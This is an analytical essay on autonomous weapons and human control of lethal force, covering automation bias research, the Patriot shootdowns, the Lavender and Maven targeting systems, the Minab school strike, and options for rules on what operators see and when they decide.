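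Another of Lewis's findings is a problem for Arkin's argument. In Afghanistan, drones caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft, although they had good cameras, precise weapons and operators in no physical danger. Lewis blames complicated chains of command and failures to get information to the people who needed it. He thinks faith in the drones' precision made forces complacent, so they used inadequate procedures. The finding is specific to that time and place, as he notes, but an army that trusted its autonomous weapons could make the same mistake.

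### Automatic systems that protect people

Some automatic systems clearly save lives. Missile defences such as the Phalanx are one example, because sailors can die when a ship fails to respond in time. In 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark, whose crew had not fired at them, and 37 sailors died. The lives that missile defences save are hard to count, because doing so requires an estimate of what each missile would have hit.

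The US Air Force has clearer figures for its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground and pulls it up. It works without the pilot's input, but the pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog. Disoriented, distracted or unconscious pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to these crashes. DefenceTalk quotes an official who counted 34 such crashes, with 24 deaths, between 1992 and 2004.

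The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and estimates that it can prevent 98% of ground collisions. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft on its *Auto GCAS* page. F-16s still used the system in March 2026 (Air Education and Training Command, *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*, 2026). If the system had to wait for the pilot's approval, it would fail whenever the pilot had passed out.

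These successes don't carry over well to weapons that hunt people. Searching a village for fighters is much harder than detecting the ground or an incoming missile, because fighters can disguise themselves, mix with civilians or surrender. Errors in that search kill people, whereas an unnecessary pull-up by Auto GCAS usually just spoils a manoeuvre, and Air Combat Command lists acting only when necessary among the system's design rules. Few civilian objects look like a supersonic missile, though the Patriot shootdowns show that friendly aircraft are still at risk.

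### Why a better machine might not mean fewer deaths

Arkin's comparison depends on a machine that can tell a fighter from a civilian. He admits this, and lists better recognition among the "daunting problems remaining". The governor doesn't solve the problem, because it relies on a certainty score from other software. Suppose that software gives a 99% certainty that the farm lorry is a launcher, because its training data included no loads of pipes. The governor has an order to destroy launchers and detects no hospital nearby, so it allows the attack.

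A higher threshold would prevent some of these mistakes, but it would also let more real launchers escape. A commander whose troops are under rocket fire has a strong reason to lower the threshold. No army would set its systems to hold fire until certain, because certainty is almost never available in war.

Obeying the rules may not be enough either. Lewis cites Brandon Schoettle and Michael Sivak, who found in 2015 that early self-driving cars were five times as likely to crash as ordinary cars, although the self-driving cars were never at fault. They followed the rules of the road but couldn't anticipate other drivers' mistakes. A weapon could likewise obey every coded rule and still kill a family that did something the weapon's designers had not expected.

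Recognition software is improving, so the first objection may weaken. CNAS's *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018) warns that the pace of change is a problem for any rule based on what machines can do today. Permitting a weapon because it passed one test is equally a problem, since the next version of its software may behave differently.

David Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that a ban would be counterproductive because, with responsible design and experienced operators, these weapons would make the use of force more ethical. Robert Sparrow reaches the opposite conclusion in *Robots and Respect*, after following two rounds of debate between Arkin and his critics. Sparrow thinks the case that the weapons are evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to justify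 a prohibition. Greater accuracy would not fully answer this objection, and the same is true of the argument from dignity.

Deaths could rise even if the error rate fell sharply. The number of people killed by mistake depends on how many attacks an army makes, what share of them go wrong and how many people die in each. If autonomy halves the share that go wrong but the army attacks three times as often, these deaths rise by half. In his UN paper, Arkin himself gives reasons to expect more attacks. Armies want robots partly because each mission needs fewer soldiers, and because robots let them fight over larger areas and strike deeper. But some of the new strikes would replace shelling, which could save lives even if the number of attacks rose. It is hard to guess which effect would be larger, and the answer probably differs from war to war.

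### What would settle the question

Public statements from 2026 don't provide the figures this argument needs. In September, Russia claimed that autonomous weapons reduce harm but gave no numbers, according to the United Nations transcript. The Pentagon says too little about its senior reviews for outsiders to use them to work out an error rate for American autonomous weapons. The Auto GCAS figures are public, but they concern a safety device.

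Lewis recommends comparing how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong target, and the drone study shows that analysts can do this with operational records. A fair comparison would cover the same kinds of target in similar surroundings. It should also include weapons that have both human approval and an automatic veto, since the record in Kunduz suggests that the two together might work better than either alone. Armies would have to record wrongful strikes, strikes that a person or machine called off, and the total number of attacks.

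If people hit the wrong target in 1% of attacks and machines in 0.5%, a standard statistical test would need about 4,700 attacks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A major software update could mean collecting the data again. It would be wrong to carry out that many attacks in villages to make the comparison. Lewis suggests beginning where civilians are rare or easy to recognise, such as under water and in air defence, but good results there would be little evidence of how the weapon would respond to a farm lorry.

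## What the operator must know before an attack

Requiring a person to approve each strike protects the villagers only if that person notices when the machine is wrong. An officer who sees only the label "launcher" can't do that, but one who also sees the picture, when the camera took it, and what else the software tends to mistake for a launcher has some chance of spotting the pipes. A few experiments measure that chance, and the record of three wars gives rougher evidence of what happens when people decide on real targets.

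### How automation bias arises

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, people act on wrong advice, as when the officer approves a strike on the farm lorry because the screen labels it a "launcher". In an error of omission, they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, the officer may not check whether the building next to the lorry is a school if the software has not marked it as one.

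The bias is partly a sensible habit taken too far. When software has been right forty times in a row, checking it again feels like wasted effort. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research which found that people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Operators may therefore check a more accurate system less well, though they will also have fewer mistakes to catch.

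Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that an interface can act as a "moral buffer", which lets its users feel that the computer made the decision. Officers also have a reason to agree with the software, because they must explain a mistaken decision to overrule it but can put part of the blame on the software if they follow it and are wrong.

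Two other problems can look like automation bias but need different remedies. One is loss of skill. An analyst who has let software read the images for years may be unable to tell a launcher from a lorry even when trying hard, and needs practice without the software. The other is overload. An officer may have the skill, and even doubts about a target, but face forty requests an hour. That officer needs fewer requests or more colleagues. Automation bias can affect even a skilled officer with plenty of time, because the software's label seems to have settled the matter.

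Overload may also be one cause of automation bias. *Effects of Time Pressure*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, describes a missile-planning experiment built around the hypothesis that people short of time rely more on automation to cope with the extra work. If the hypothesis is right, hiring more reviewers would reduce both overload and automation bias.

### What the experiments measured

The Tomahawk experiment that led Sharkey to oppose simple approval used an early mock-up of a control screen, on which operators chose which missile in flight to divert to a new target. Cummings found that operators were less accurate when the computer was wrong, and that more automation did not necessarily improve performance. In a later experiment, people supervised several drones at once, and those whose software acted unless they objected also showed signs of automation bias. These results make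 it likely that automation bias is real, but they are weaker evidence of how large it would be in a working command post with trained crews and finished software.

In a much larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to identify each one as friendly or enemy by its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer, though some trials included no advice. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right, and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

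People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators perform worse, by giving them confidence in the software before they understand how it fails.

In May 2025, researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. The comparison covered only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice themselves. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group.

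Those percentages are based on trials that include many in which the AI's advice was correct. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the paper's statistical model estimates rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The difference between the groups is still encouraging. The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI explain it, but say they can't prove this. The cadets were also much better at the task to begin with (77% correct in practice, against 52% for the public), though the model adjusts for that.

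The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This probably doesn't mean that an army would throw away that many valid targets, because the paper counts anyone who did not switch answers as having rejected the advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind, and the paper counts 516. So the total seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice and who had no reason to change it. For the same reason, some of those who "resisted" wrong advice had made the same mistake as the machine.

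People sometimes reject correct information from a machine, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did with the airliner's altitude. But the West Point figures don't show how common this is.

The experiment probably overstates how well reviewers would perform in war. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer approving a nomination usually sees the machine's answer first. About half the advice was wrong, so participants had good reason to stay alert. The experiment also measured only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and not whether they would notice something the software had missed, such as a school.

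### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an air-defence system that the US Army sent to Iraq in 2003. Its radar detects and classifies objects in the air, and a computer at a control station manages the launch of missiles against them. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the manufacturer, Raytheon, describes this as "automated operations" with a human override. The system needs the speed of automation against missiles, but in Iraq friendly aircraft were also flying in the same airspace.

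Kevin Main and David Williams died when the British Tornado was lost in late March, and Nathan White died when the American F/A-18 was lost in early April. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that in both cases the system had identified a friendly jet as an enemy missile.

The crews had very little time to question this. Cummings writes that a crew had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, and that the displays were confusing and often wrong. According to the British military inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, that crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but even a minute is short for a crew with no other source of information. The inquiry found that the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew was largely cut off from units that might have known about the Tornado.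 It also found that the computer's criteria for an enemy radar-hunting missile were very broad, and that the Tornado had not answered the electronic signal used to identify aircraft.

American investigators found similar weaknesses. An Army briefing on two of the incidents said electronic identification had shown "low reliability", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the system worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

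In 2004, the general in charge of Army air defence asked the Army Research Laboratory to examine the crews' performance. According to *Not by widgets alone* in Armed Forces Journal, the general was concerned about a "lack of vigilance", too little awareness of what the screens showed and "unwarranted trust in automation". John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the laboratory with long experience of Patriot, puts more of the blame on the machine and the Army. In *Controlling armed robots*, he calls the core issue brittleness, meaning that automation can't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases, and adds that inadequate training made it worse. The Army was by then slowly backing away from using Patriot in fully automatic mode.

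Automation bias was therefore only part of the cause. An alert crew would still have had an unreliable identification signal, a screen showing the aircraft as a missile, and only seconds to question it. More data on that screen might have made things worse. The crew needed information before the alarm, such as which friendly aircraft would return along which routes, and a warning that the software was liable to mistake them for missiles.

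### Lavender

Israel's war in Gaza raised the same question about software that recommends targets to people who have more time to decide. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation published by the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call on 3 April 2024, reports that an AI system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants. The investigation relies on unnamed sources.

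The sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found that it had been right about a person's links to Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists. Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had picked a name. One source described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and said that a person normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

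The Israeli army agrees that it used AI to guide its operations but says the output is only advisory and people make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike was probably incorrect. In their view, Lavender's use reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that no one can fully judge such claims unless the army opens its systems to outsiders.

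The system's existence and its use in intelligence work are well established, but the 20-second and 90% figures remain detailed allegations by people who said they were involved. The army's general statement that people decide does not contradict these allegations, because a person can make the final decision in 20 seconds.

Even if the 90% figure is right, it measures only how often the named man had links to Hamas. A reviewer should also ask whether he was a lawful target, whether he was in the building and who else was inside. An error rate of 10% across even 20,000 names would mean 2,000 people wrongly linked to Hamas. Checking that a target is male would catch few of those errors, because men wrongly linked to Hamas would pass the check too.

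### AI targeting in Iran

The American military has been more open about using AI in the war against Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. It publicly confirmed that it used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). The main one was Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports to help staff find targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help.

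*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, says Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. "Supported" could mean anything from proposing a target to showing it on a map. Accounts differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic model that worked with Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* says Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The two accounts may describe the same work, since a point of interest becomes a target once an officer accepts it.

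On the first morning, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor counts 156 civilians killed, about 120 of them children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. Two officials told The Intercept that American investigators had concluded in preliminary findings that the United States carried out the attack (*Pentagon Report*, 2026). In September, experts commissioned by the UN Human Rights Council found that the school building was the intended point of impact (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). The US government rejected their report, and by late November the Pentagon had not released its own.

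Most of what is known about the error comes from officials and other sources who spoke to reporters, but their accounts are consistent. American files still listed the building as part of a naval facility after it had become a school. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarized by The Decoder, an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people who needed it because their systems weren't connected. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites three sources who told CNN that the target-development software contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency".

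No published finding establishes that AI caused the mistake. Investigators examined the possibility, and media reports cite over-reliance on AI alongside the outdated intelligence and the ignored warnings. A wrong database entry can get people killed without any AI, but AI can deliver that entry to a commander faster and among a thousand others. Larry Lewis, whose study of civilian casualties in Afghanistan found similar unchecked assumptions, told O'Connor that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up this type of error.

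The number of strikes on the first day doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target either, because staff can prepare a target list months before a war. The important fact about the school is when somebody last looked at it. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* puts the number of pupils present at 170 to 264, so a recent look at the site on a school day might well have revealed them.

Evidence is lacking that AI targeting has reduced such mistakes. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found none in early American use of the technology in Somalia, where civilian harm rose after the US introduced it. That doesn't prove the software caused the rise, since a military that finds more targets may also strike more often.

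### A thousand nominations

Two reviewers can both be formally in the loop for every strike, yet let through very different numbers of wrong targets. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 90% are right, the accuracy that Abraham's sources gave for Lavender. Of the 100 wrong targets, a reviewer who catches 20% lets 80 through, and one who catches 80% lets 20 through.

A reviewer also rejects some valid targets. The rejection rates in this table are invented for illustration.

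| Reviewer | Wrong targets caught (of 100) | Valid targets rejected (of 900) | Strikes approved | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |
| Hurried | 20 | 18 | 962 | 80 (8.3%) |
| Careful | 80 | 90 | 830 | 20 (2.4%) |
| Rejects 80% at random | 80 | 720 | 200 | 20 (10%) |

The last row shows why a rule should not be based on the catch rate alone. Someone who rejects four out of five nominations without looking catches as many wrong ones as the careful reviewer, but also rejects 720 valid targets, and the share of strikes that are wrong stays at 10%. The careful reviewer prevents 60 more wrong strikes than the hurried one and rejects 72 more valid targets.

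Whether that is a good exchange depends on the targets. If a rejected target is a launcher firing at a town, people may die because of the rejection. But most rejections can be temporary, unlike a strike on a school. The careful reviewer sends back 170 nominations, which a second team with better pictures could review in far less time than the full thousand.

The example also leaves out that some wrong nominations will be harder to catch than others. The software is most likely to mistake a lorry for a launcher when the lorry looks like one, and a person looking at the same picture will often make the same mistake. To do much better than the software, a reviewer needs information that the software lacked or did not use.

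### What a rule could require the operator to see

A rule can list facts that must be in front of the person who approves a strike. It could require at least these five:

| Fact | What the screen would show | Mistake it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the identification | The picture or signal itself, beside the label | Approving a name or a label without seeing why the software chose it |
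| Age of the evidence | The date of the latest picture and of the last check on how people use the site | Striking a former naval building that is now a school |
| Civilians present | A current estimate and the time of the last look | Firing as pupils leave |
| Expected effects | How far the blast and fragments reach, and what is within that distance | Accepting harm that nobody has estimated |
| Known failures | Objects and conditions that the software handles badly | Trusting a label that the software gave in fog |

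The Minab strike is the strongest case for showing operators the age of the evidence. If CNN's sources are right, it also shows that a warning is not enough, because the software warned staff that the intelligence was old and they carried on. A rule could require the software to block approval of a strike on any fixed site unless someone has confirmed the site's current use within, say, the past month. A senior officer could lift the block, but would have to sign for it. The signature matters because, as the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues, a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of the recklessness or knowledge that a war crime requires.

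A US programme would have supplied part of the third fact. The country's 2022 strategy for reducing civilian harm called for mapping the presence of civilians in real time before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, and that current and former officials think its policies would almost certainly have reduced harm to civilians since then. Those officials may be defending their own work, but the officers at Minab lacked the information the programme was meant to provide.

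The Pentagon has measured some of Maven's known failures. Air Force Times, citing data published in 2024, reports that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. The software has surely improved since, so the drop in accuracy matters more than the exact numbers. An operator who knows only the overall figure will trust the software far too much in fog.

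None of the experiments tested a full list like this, and a longer list could backfire. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Five facts are probably manageable, but people would not read through fifty.

#### An independent second source

A rule could also require a second, independent source of evidence. Two officers who read the same label would count as one source, as would two programs that draw on the same old database. A radio intercept that matches the video would qualify as a second source, as would a new satellite picture of a site identified earlier.

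A second check is more useful the more independent it is of the first. If the careful reviewer misses 20 wrong targets and an independent second check catches 80% of them, 4 remain. If both checks rely on a file that still lists the school as a naval building, the second will miss that error too.

The same research found that the most effective designs make people verify the machine's output independently. One simple way would be to show an officer the picture without the label and ask what it is, much as the aircraft experiments did. No experiment described here compared this approach with the usual one, so the size of the benefit is unknown. After Minab, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. AI could be very good at finding a forgotten note from 2019, but only if someone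 connects it to the system that holds the note.

#### Shown uncertainty

The software could display a confidence score with each identification, so that operators check "launcher, 62%" more carefully than "launcher, 98%". The West Point study offers some support for this. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told the source had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. Comparable members of the public changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Trained people may use information about reliability that others ignore. But the cadets were reacting to a description of the source, not to a score on each picture.

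A score is also only useful if it is calibrated, meaning that nine in ten targets scored at 90% are correctly identified. A score calibrated over open desert may be badly wrong over a wooded village. Someone also has to set the minimum score for a strike. If Kahn and colleagues are right about Lavender, that threshold affected the number of mistakes more than any individual review did. The rule should specify who sets the threshold and require a record each time that person lowers it.

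#### A minimum review time

A minimum review time for each nomination is the easiest requirement to write and audit. At 20 seconds each, one person can approve 1,000 nominations in under six hours. At ten minutes each, the same list takes 167 hours, or 21 people working an eight-hour shift. A large army can spare 21 people for this, especially when software has reduced the staff it needs for targeting. According to Kahn and colleagues, Maven allowed twenty people in one American corps to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 Iraq war.

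The evidence that extra time alone helps is weak. The aircraft experiments allowed ten seconds at most, so they can't show what ten minutes would do. The team behind the 2021 Kabul strike had eight hours and still struck the wrong target. Extra time helps only if the officer has something to check and a way to check it. A fixed minimum review time would also be useless to a Patriot crew facing a real missile, so it would have to apply only to planned strikes and other attacks that can wait.

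#### Planted test cases

The remaining option is to slip nominations that are known to be wrong into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security does something similar with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. This would measure the number the whole worked example depends on. Neither the Israeli nor the American military appears to have published such a figure for its own reviewers.

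Fifty planted cases are enough to tell a careful team from one that approves targets with little checking. If a team catches 40 of the 50, its true catch rate is probably between about 67% and 89%. If it catches 10, the rate is probably between 11% and 33%. Planting valid targets would also show how many good ones the team rejects. Planted cases may keep reviewers alert, since people become less watchful when the machine is always right, but this effect is inferred from the research on accuracy and has not been tested.

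Strict safeguards must keep planted cases from reaching a weapon, because the result would be a real attack on a place chosen for being the wrong target. The software should remove each case as soon as the reviewer has answered. The cases must also resemble real mistakes. Any team would look good if tested on a picture of a tractor in an empty field, so some planted files should be up to date in every respect except one. An example is a file on a naval building that closed years ago and has had a playground since.

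## When the human decision must be made

An officer can have every relevant fact and still approve a strike that is wrong by the time the weapon carries it out. On 28 May 2025, the Chair of the Geneva group asked states how closely the human decision has to precede the strike (Varella, 2025, *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*). He asked whether direct control or oversight is always needed while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise judgement more indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects anything. He also asked which circumstances determine how much control is necessary, and when.

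### How states answered

Australia, Brazil, France, Germany and others said direct control is not always necessary. Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects a target. France wanted people to exercise control when programming the weapon and by limiting the mission's time, space and objectives. It added that some situations would require more direct control during use, such as deactivating the weapon where feasible.

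Austria held that people need control in both the development and the engagement phase. It also pointed out that indirect control does not have to come earlier than direct control. This corrects the Chair's questions, which do not separate how direct control is from when it is exercised. For example, a sailor who blocks a gun from firing in one direction while a missile is approaching exercises indirect control at the last moment. Control can also be fairly direct but early, as when an officer picks out a particular bridge a week before the attack.

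Human Rights Watch (2025) made the clearest demand about timing. It said that people should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before", because a judgement about proportionality made hours earlier may no longer hold. It accepted that control need not be absolute.

When the human decision must be made depends on when an attack begins, and lawyers disagree about that. SIPRI (2021) treats the timing of duties under international humanitarian law (IHL) as a separate issue from who holds them and what they require. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it. If the attack began only when the weapon selected a target, no human could make the legal assessment, because no human is involved at that point. The ICRC also cites the mine protocol to the Convention on Certain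 Conventional Weapons, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine.

On that reading, a commander who launches a drone on a six-hour search has decided "at the time of attack" even if the drone strikes in the sixth hour. Human Rights Watch's demand therefore depends mostly on the words "not long before", for which it gave no time limit. Under the ICRC's reading, the commander must still be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time in the period, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. This gets harder as the mission gets longer.

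Ireland suggested that weapons on the open sea might need less direct control than weapons in towns, and that targets which are hard to distinguish need more human judgement. France added other factors, including the type of learning a system uses and how its surroundings and targets might change. Human Rights Watch distrusted this reasoning because governments had said that cluster munitions would be safe against tanks in a desert, and then used them in towns. It thought the level of control should determine where a weapon may be used, not the other way round.

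The United States opposed the term "context-appropriate human judgement and control" altogether. In March 2026, it proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, and many delegations objected (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). A commander can show good faith and care entirely before launch, so the American phrase would not have specified when the human decision must be made.

### Too little time: missile defence

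Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 25 km away. The curve of the Earth often hides a missile skimming the waves until it is about that close. The missile arrives in about 83 seconds if it travels at 300 metres a second, or in 25 seconds at 1,000 metres a second.

The crew has less time than this to decide, because the defence must also track the missile and hit it some distance from the ship. The time left for a human decision is

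*time to decide = (detection distance − interception distance) ÷ missile speed − tracking time − interceptor's flight time*

The figures below assume that tracking and classifying the missile takes five seconds. The gun must open fire when the missile is 2 km away. The interceptor, a defensive missile, takes ten seconds to meet the attacking missile 10 km away.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
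|---|---|---|
| Time until it hits the ship | 83 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Time to decide whether to fire the gun | 72 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Time to decide whether to launch the interceptor | 35 seconds | None |

If four of the faster missiles arrive together, the gun crew has less than five seconds for each.

Crews deal with this by choosing in advance a mode that sets how much the system does by itself. Depending on the mode, the system only displays what the radar detects, recommends a shot and waits for approval, or fires at anything that meets set criteria unless someone stops it. The Aegis system on American cruisers and destroyers has settings across this range. The criteria for firing can include an object's speed, height and heading, and whether it answers an electronic identification signal.

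Crews can also limit automatic fire to a sector, which is a range of directions and distances. A captain with a hostile coast to the west and friendly ships to the east might allow automatic fire only westward, and only at low objects flying faster than 200 metres a second. Those settings would spare a helicopter, which is too slow, and an airliner at cruising height. A friendly fighter returning low from the west would still be in danger. On land, the crew of a gun that shoots down mortar shells can prevent it from firing in directions where its own rounds would fall on houses or cross a flight path.

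The advance decision can be wrong too. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett was in an automatic mode when the nearby battleship USS Missouri released chaff, strips of material that confuse radar. The gun fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the Missouri. Blocking the gun from firing into the sector around the battleship would have prevented this but left a gap in the frigate's defences. In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the computer's very broad criteria for an enemy missile were likewise in place before the Tornado appeared on anyone's screen.

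So for fast defences, the human decision worth regulating is the choice of mode, criteria and sector. The Interagency Institute, a research group, told the May 2025 meeting that human control is meaningful only while operations move at a pace people can follow. A crew can meet that condition when choosing its settings before an attack, but probably not when approving four shots in 18 seconds.

The need for speed doesn't justify every automatic weapon, however. The ICRC argues that if a weapon acts too fast for a person to prevent harm to civilians, and a slower one is feasible, the rules on precautions may require the slower one. A ship's crew facing a supersonic missile has no slower option, but soldiers at a checkpoint usually do, since they can put up barriers that stop a car and give them time to see who is in it.

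### Too much time: the long search

When a drone searches for hours, people have plenty of time to decide, but the facts they relied on may change afterward.

Suppose an officer looks at the woods behind the village and sees no civilians. From then on, civilians enter at random, on average once every two hours. The chance that none has entered after a time *t* is

*P = e^(−t/T)*

where *T* is the average time between arrivals and *e* is about 2.718. After ten minutes, *t/T* is 1/12 and the chance is about 92%. After two hours, it is about 37%.

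The formula can also be solved for the longest acceptable delay. If a commander will accept a risk *r* that someone has entered since the last look, that delay is −*T* × ln(1 − *r*), where ln is the natural logarithm. The arrival rates below are invented for illustration.

| Place | Average time between arrivals | None after 10 minutes | None after 2 hours | Longest delay for a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
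| Village street | 10 minutes | 37% | Almost 0% | 31 seconds |
| Woods behind the village | 2 hours | 92% | 37% | 6 minutes |
| Remote desert | 2 days | 99.7% | 96% | 2.5 hours |

A single time limit for all autonomous weapons would therefore make little sense, because a limit strict enough for the street would be needlessly strict in the desert.

The model assumes that the area was empty at the last look, arrivals are independent, and their average rate is constant. A family arriving together counts as one arrival. The model does not account for people leaving, or for the chance that someone who enters the woods never comes near the launcher. It therefore estimates how long the officer's information stays accurate, not how many people will die.

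The constant rate is the least realistic assumption. Pupils leave school at a fixed hour, so a check made five minutes before the bell is much less reliable than the formula suggests. Fighting also changes the rate, because shelling in one village sends families onto the roads to the next. A commander who knows the school timetable should use it instead of the average rate.

The formula also does not supply the 5%. IHL contains no such number, and a commander might reasonably accept more risk to stop a launcher that is firing at a town than to destroy an empty one.

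#### A loitering munition

Suppose the commander checks the woods and immediately launches a munition that can circle for two hours. If it finds the launcher in the last minute, there is a 37% chance that nobody has entered the woods since the check. If it is equally likely to strike at any moment in the two hours, the average chance is about 63%. If the munition sends a picture every ten minutes, and may continue only when an operator confirms from the picture that the woods are still empty, the chance at the moment of the strike never falls below 92%.

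The same calculation can also start with the level of control and find where the weapon could be used, which is the order Human Rights Watch prefers. A munition that goes an hour without a human look meets the 5% limit only where civilians arrive less than about once every 19 and a half hours, which rules out the woods. This doesn't fully answer the worry about cluster munitions, because an army that owns the weapon can ignore the limit, but others can then accuse the army of ignoring it.

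#### A vehicle on a road

A vehicle's status as a lawful target can change, as well as its surroundings. Suppose an officer sees soldiers climb into a civilian lorry and approves a strike on it. Like the bus in the ICRC's example, the lorry is a lawful target only while the army is using it. If such uses last 40 minutes on average and can end at any moment, the same formula gives a 78% chance that the lorry is still in military use ten minutes later.

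If the lorry is standing in the woods, the chance that both facts the officer needs hold is 78% of 92%, or about 72%. If it is moving at 60 km an hour, it has gone ten kilometres, and the earlier look at its surroundings is almost useless. The munition may also detect a different lorry. The ICRC warns that a weapon sent to attack utility trucks commandeered by soldiers could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

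Keeping the lorry in view solves most of this, because an operator who has watched it continuously knows that it is the same lorry and that the soldiers haven't climbed out.

### Options for a timing rule

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS lists duration as something to limit, but does not limit the time between the last human assessment and the strike. A rule could limit that time in several ways, each with different effects on the legal duty to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. According to the ICRC, advance instructions alone do not satisfy that duty, and those responsible should keep collecting information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack.

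**Approval at the moment of strike** makes the duty easiest to carry out, because the person approving the strike is watching when a change would be visible. It suits remotely piloted drones over populated places. Even then, a missile may fly for half a minute, and the chance that someone arrives in that time is about 0.4% in the woods but 5% on the village street, so it matters whether the operator can still divert the missile. This option doesn't suit missile defence, and it prevents a drone from attacking when the enemy jams its link.

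**A maximum delay since the last human assessment** suits a munition with an intermittent radio link. Each new assessment restarts the time limit, and the weapon may not strike after the limit expires. The rule has to define an assessment as a review of current evidence about both the target and its surroundings, or an operator could restart the limit by glancing at a label. A short maximum delay limits how long the commander can be unaware of a change, but the duty to cancel still applies between assessments. For example, if a patrol radios that children are in the woods, the commander must call off the attack if possible.

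**A maximum mission length** is the simplest option and works without a communications link. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) proposes a legal duty to control the time, duration and location of every use, so even campaigners for strict control see a place for such limits. A 1907 Hague convention provides a precedent for a specific time limit, requiring unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them.

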